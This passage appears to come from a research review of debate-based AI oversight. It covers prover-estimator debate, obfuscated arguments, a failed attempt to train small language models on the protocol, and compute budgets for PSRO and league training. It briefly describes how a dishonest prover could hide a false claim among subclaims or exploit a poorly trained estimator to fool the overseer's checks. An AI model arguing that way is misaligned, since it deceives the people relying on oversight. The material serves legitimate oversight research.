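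Part of that lead came from a badly trained baseline. Only attempts with a correct verdict entered the training data. A verifier that rarely accepts programs is mostly right when it rejects them, so it learned from its own rejections and accepted even less. This happened to both the lone verifier and the one in debate. Replacing the verifier's verdict with the true label in some attempts, less often as training went on, largely fixed the problem. This change made the lone verifier much more accurate but had only a small effect on the average accuracy of the interactive protocols, so their advantage must have shrunk. It also reduced the share of programs that the verifier misjudged in all ten attempts, for every protocol and particularly for debate.

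### An estimator that has to keep up with the prover

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reverses the order and lets the prover lead. Its protocol addresses *obfuscated arguments*, where a prover splits a false claim into many subclaims so that nobody, including the prover, can find the false one, and a critic who has to name the flaw would lose.

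The estimator only has to give a probability for each subclaim, not name the false one. The prover then picks one subclaim to pursue and predicts whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. That subclaim is split in turn, and the debate ends with a human judging a simple claim. If one of ten subclaims is false and neither player can tell which, the estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The prover will usually pick a true one, where the estimate is off by only ten points, so the prover gains little.

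This game is zero-sum, and the guarantee requires an approximate prover-leading Stackelberg equilibrium. For every strategy the prover might choose, the estimator's reply must be within α of its best response, and the prover must be within α of its own best result given those replies. If the prover can answer all the subclaims and its arguments are stable, it then gives the correct answer with a probability above 1 − 5ε, provided that

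$$\alpha<\frac{\varepsilon}{\rho^{\,d+1}}$$

Here *d* is the depth of the recursion, and ρ measures how fragile the arguments are. If each subclaim has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ% chance of being wrong. For 90% accuracy with ρ = 2 and a depth of 3, α must be below 0.00125, in a game where the final-round reward can be as large as 1. With ρ = 4, α must be below 0.0001. Training might succeed with worse responses than the proof allows, but there is no guarantee that it will.

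The prover has to lead because the proof builds the estimator for a specific prover, using that prover's abilities against it. The estimator needs more computation than the prover, and the bound on its size grows roughly eightfold with each additional subclaim per step. The proof constructs the estimator by gradient descent, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that this algorithm "cannot be run" because every step needs the true answers. The theorem therefore shows that a good estimator exists but doesn't show that reinforcement learning will find it.

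They suggest that a developer can tell whether training has worked from the prover's average payoff, since a prover that can't argue properly should fall below a known threshold. This check also depends on the estimator, because a dishonest prover can score well against an estimator that is far from its best response to that prover. Before trusting the payoff, a developer would have to freeze the prover and train new estimators against it. The signal is also small, since an honest prover is guaranteed an average payoff of only 0.0625 with ρ = 2 and a depth of 3.

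### A first test with language models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models on this protocol, using multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. The prover and estimator both started from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct but had separate weights. Larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, served as the oracle, which used a majority vote over several checks to decide whether claims were true.

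Each of up to 100 iterations had these steps:

1. Sample a batch of claims and run three debates on each.
2. Update the estimator to reduce its *Brier score*, the squared difference between its probability and the oracle's label (1 for true, 0 for false).
3. In every fifth iteration, also update the prover with GRPO and a KL penalty toward the starting model. Its reward favours finding subclaims that the estimator misjudges and reaching correct answers.

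The estimator barely improved. Its Brier score avoided some of the worst values seen without training but kept fluctuating, and its smoothed accuracy stayed around 0.6 with no upward trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its KL divergence from the starting model stayed almost flat, so the prover had hardly changed. Runs with 3B and 8B models gave much the same results. In a sample debate from the trained 3B model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it had the passage.

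Guan and Hou conclude that gradient-based training can't necessarily learn the behaviour that is incentivised at equilibrium. They call this mismatch structural and not merely a matter of scale, but say their results don't refute the protocol.

The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that the estimator didn't become calibrated even against a nearly fixed opponent. The prover was updated every fifth iteration, so at most 20 times in the main run and about 24 times in the 120 iterations of the 8B run, and it hardly changed. Since the estimator also had labels for its predictions, cycling or a badly chosen ratio of updates can't easily explain its failure. More likely causes are a model too weak for long passages, noisy labels and incoherent subclaims, all of which Guan and Hou list among their difficulties. The flat KL divergence is also hard to reconcile with the claim in their abstract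 that agents converged to strategies that exploit the estimator's weaknesses.

The training also departed from the protocol. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' game, the estimator's reward is the negative of the prover's, and human judgement enters only at the end. Guan and Hou's estimator instead learned from oracle labels for subclaims, which would be unavailable on the hard questions debate is meant for. These labels should have made its task easier, so its failure suggests how hard calibration can be. But the estimator never came near the best response the theorem assumes, so the theorem doesn't apply to this run.

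Guan and Hou propose doing the work in a more informative order. They would first make the oracle's labels reliable and collect coherent subclaims, then train the estimator alone until it is calibrated on new subclaims. After that, they would train the prover and estimator together, with many estimator updates per prover update and a slower learning rate for the prover. Varying the ratio of updates would test the leader–follower schedule, which they could not do with their single setting of five to one.

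## What each regime costs in compute

Comparing critics, opponent pools or update schedules takes many training runs, so the regimes researchers will try on debaters depend partly on how much compute each one needs. Self-play trains a single model, while the other regimes train more models or train them more often. PSRO also plays extra debates to fill its payoff table.

### The parts of a bill

The compute each regime needs depends on how many debates, gradient updates, learners, payoff-table entries and judge verdicts it requires, and on how many best responses must be computed one after another.

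Let *p* be the price of playing one debate, *g* the price of computing gradients for one side of it, and *j* the price of judging it. If every update uses *D* debates, a best response trained for *S* updates costs

$$B = S\,D\,(p+g+j)$$

The table shows how much compute each regime uses for proposer–critic debate. *T* is the number of updates per learner, *R* the number of rounds, *K* the number of debates per payoff-table entry and *L* the number of learners in a league.

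| Regime | Cost | What has to run in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | *T D* (*p* + 2*g* + *j*) | *T* updates |
| Fictitious play | 2*R B* | *R* best responses |
| PSRO | 2*R B* + (*R* + 1)² *K* (*p* + *j*) | *R* best responses, with new table entries after each |
| League | *L T D* (*p* + *g* + *j*) | *T* updates |

Self-play computes gradients for both sides of each debate because both learn from it. Against a frozen opponent, only one side learns, although the developer must still generate both sides' arguments. The 2*R* counts one best response for the proposer and one for the critic in every round. In a symmetric debate, both sides can share one pool, so PSRO needs only one best response per round, as in the symmetric games that Hennes and colleagues study.

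Debates within an update, payoff table entries and the two roles' best responses can all be run in parallel, but PSRO's rounds have to run one after another. A league's learners all train at the same time, so twelve learners take about as long as one if they have twelve times the hardware.

### AlphaStar and OpenAI Five

Vinyals and colleagues trained each of AlphaStar's 12 learners for 44 days on 32 TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. That makes 12 × 32 × 44 = 16,896 TPU-days, or about 405,000 TPU-hours. Half of the TPUs computed moves in training games and half computed updates to the learners.

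The games ran on ordinary processors. Each learner had 16,000 matches in progress at once, which took the equivalent of about 150 processors with 28 cores each. The whole league therefore ran 192,000 matches at once on roughly 50,000 cores.

Nine of the 12 learners were exploiters, so they accounted for three quarters of the TPU time. The three main agents alone would have used 4,224 TPU-days. Adding the exploiters therefore quadrupled the TPU time, in return for the gains in strength and robustness seen in the smaller tests described earlier. The payoff table needed no TPUs of its own, because the extra evaluation games that supplemented the league's estimates ran on CPUs.

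OpenAI Five had a single learner but still needed a lot of compute, which Berner and colleagues estimate at 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is one day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the total is about 6.7 × 10²² operations. Training took 180 days, spread over ten months, and used up to 1,536 GPUs for the updates alone. The agent played old versions of itself in 20% of games, which required no additional learner.

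Converting between these two figures depends on how busy the TPUs were, because TPU-days count hardware in use rather than computation, which petaflop/s-days count. Berner and colleagues say that contemporary projects, including the StarCraft one, "matched or slightly exceeded our scale". Self-play run for long enough can therefore use about as much compute as a league.

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five used small networks, with 139 million and about 159 million weights. They needed a lot of compute mostly because of the number of games they played. At about 50,000 steps per second, one AlphaStar learner processed about 190 billion steps in 44 days, including repeated use of the same data. A language-model debater is far larger but starts with most of its skills, so the compute needed for debate can't be estimated simply by scaling up either system's total.

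### The price of one debate run

The propose–critique–decide project, which used 512 debates per update, is a better starting point. In the long version of the protocol, each debate had six pieces of text, including private reasoning, of at most 768 tokens (word fragments) each. The table gives the project's token counts and the prices it paid to train Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| Use | Tokens per debate | Price per million tokens | Cost per debate |
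|---|---|---|---|
| reading earlier text | about 10,000 | $0.12 | 0.12 cents |
| writing new text | about 4,500 | $0.30 | 0.14 cents |
| computing gradients for both sides | nearly 8,000 | $0.36 | 0.28 cents |

A debate costs about half a cent. The project rounds the cost of an update to about $2.50, or $250 for a run of 100 updates. A large part of that comes from running eight debates per question, which the team's first estimates overlooked. Research also takes more than one run, and testing four configurations three times each costs about $3,000.

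These figures exclude the judge. A judge that reads the four public statements and answers with a single word would add about $20 to a run, assuming it is priced the same as the debaters. If it reasons for 768 tokens and gives eight separate verdicts per debate, as many as Kenton and colleagues sampled, it would add about $250 and double the cost of the run. Processing the transcript once for all eight verdicts would reduce the $250 to roughly $110.

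### An estimated PSRO budget for debaters

The following budget for training debaters with PSRO is an estimate based on those compute figures. It assumes ten rounds, two roles and 100 updates per best response. Each role ends with 11 policies (the starting model and ten best responses), and every proposer plays every critic 400 times.

| Item | Quantity | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| best responses | 20 runs, 1,024,000 debates | at most $5,000 |
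| payoff table | 121 entries, 48,400 debates | about $120 |
| judge, one-word verdict | 1,072,400 verdicts | about $400 |
| judge, eight reasoned verdicts per debate (instead of one) | 8.6 million verdicts | about $5,100 |

The $5,000 is an upper limit because it assumes the self-play price, which includes gradients for both sides. Training only one side costs about a quarter less, so the twenty runs would cost closer to $4,000.

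Best responses account for most of the compute in either case. Training one takes 51,200 debates, more than the entire table, and the table's debates need no gradients. The table is therefore inexpensive to improve. Halving the standard error of every win rate takes 1,600 debates per entry and raises the table's cost to about $490.

The table grows with the square of the number of rounds, so the cost of adding to it each round would eventually match the cost of the best responses. Round *k* adds 2*k* + 1 entries, at about a dollar each. The new entries in one round would cost as much as two best responses, at $250 each, after about 245 rounds.

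The least certain assumption is that 100 updates are enough to train a best response. In the propose–critique–decide project, the critic's behaviour was still changing after 50 updates, and nobody has tested how close a debater gets to a best response in 100. If each response needs 500 updates, the twenty runs cost up to $25,000. Later rounds may also need more training than early ones, because the opponents are harder to beat.

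Checking the result costs extra under any regime. Training five attackers per role for 100 updates each would add up to $2,500, half what the best responses cost.

Human verdicts would change the picture completely. At an assumed $1 each, judging every debate once would cost more than $1 million.

### A league or a larger model

The next table compares regimes that all need 1,000 sequential updates, which fictitious play and PSRO split into ten rounds of 100. The last column assumes that a larger or newer model takes ten times as much compute per token, which the propose–critique–decide paper describes as easily possible. The figures again exclude judge calls.

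| Regime | At the project's prices | With a model ten times as expensive |
|---|---|---|
| self-play, one learner | $2,500 | $25,000 |
| fictitious play, two roles | at most $5,000 | at most $50,000 |
| PSRO, two roles | at most $5,120 | at most $51,200 |
| league, 12 learners | at most $30,000 | at most $300,000 |

Debate has two roles, compared with StarCraft's three races, so a league with four learners per role would have eight learners and cost up to $20,000.

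A developer could also spend PSRO's $5,000 on a 12-learner league, but each learner would get only about 167 updates. Exploiters that reset to the starting model would have little time to catch up with the main debaters, as in TStarBot-X.

Longer arguments also multiply the cost. Raising the limit from 768 to 7,680 tokens makes every part of a debate nearly ten times as long, because each side has more to write and more to read. With the more expensive model as well, PSRO would cost about $500,000 and the 12-learner league about $3 million. These figures may be too low, because memory use also grows with length.

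Hard research questions probably need such lengths. A budget of $5,000 is realistic for testing whether PSRO makes small debaters less exploitable, but it is little help in estimating the cost of training a frontier model this way.

### Sampling can cost more than training

Best-of-N sampling avoids gradient updates, but it isn't always cheaper. In its main experiment, Arcadia Alignment made roughly 52,500 calls to Claude Sonnet 4.6 per question. The calls for one question cost about $500 at batch prices, as much as two 100-update runs in the propose–critique–decide project. At that rate, all 28 questions would cost about $14,000.

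The judge cost only about $3 per question, or half an hour on one H200 GPU, because it was a smaller model that produced one token per verdict.

Most of the money went into rebuttals, the last round of the debate. Without them, a question needs 2,550 calls, or about $25 if all calls cost the same. Adding another round with 20 replies to each rebuttal would require a million more calls and cost about $9,500 per question. Arcadia Alignment turned off the debaters' private reasoning to save money. This made some critiques less convincing because the critic raised false objections before finding a real flaw.

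A developer who only wants a quick attack on a trained proposer doesn't need the full set of samples. Picking the best of ten critiques for one solution takes ten critic calls and ten verdicts.

### Savings measured in small games

PSRO divides its compute differently in small games. Zhou and colleagues (2022) allowed 10,000 games of poker for each best response and 1,000 for each entry in the payoff table. They count 11 million games for a run with 100 policies, including 10 million for the table. Leaving out the table is therefore enough to explain the tenfold data saving they report for their own method, Efficient PSRO.

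Liu and colleagues (2026) likewise save time by dropping the table, in *Simulation-Free PSRO*. With *N* players who each have *M* policies, the newest policies add

$$\left(M^N-(M-1)^N\right)K$$

games to the table. For four players, ten policies each and 1,000 games per entry, that is about 3.4 million games, compared with roughly 10,000 to train a best response. With two players, it is only 19,000.

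In the paper's tests, standard PSRO took 2.58 times as long as the new method in Leduc hold'em, 1.81 times as long in two-player Goofspiel and 6.23 times as long in three-player Goofspiel. These savings won't carry over to debate, which has two players and takes a lot of compute to train. Removing the table would reduce the compute budget above by only about 2 to 3%, before counting judging, and the developer would lose the most reliable way to calculate the final mixture.

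Sharing training games between the two roles looks more useful. In their 2026 work on joint experience, Bighashdel and colleagues ran 100 rounds of PSRO on Leduc hold'em, with 10,000 games per best response. Standard PSRO used two million training games. Their version with targeted exploration used one million and was almost as accurate. It matched PSRO when they also trained each player separately in every tenth round, which brings the total to about 1.1 million games by the schedule they describe.

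Halving the number of games would cut the compute for debate by only about a third, on the estimates above, because both roles would still need gradient updates. The saving may be even smaller. The poker experiments calculated best responses from recorded games by value iteration, an exact planning method that would be infeasible for debate. Policy-gradient training works best on text that the learner has just written, and recorded debates from an old mixture would contain little of it. The team did train neural networks in three simple simulations of moving agents, where the shared-data method again came close to PSRO, but these simulations are also much smaller than debate.

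Global PSRO leads in card games, but it may not use less compute for debate, because the extra candidates and attackers it trains each round could cancel out the benefit of needing fewer rounds.

For debaters, shortening each best-response run could save the most money. Efficient PSRO starts each response from the previous one. If that cut the average run from 100 updates to 50, it would save up to $2,500 of the $5,000, far more than removing the table. But a debater that starts as an Overload specialist may keep refining Overload and never discover Rebuttal, and the poker results don't show how often that would happen with language models.
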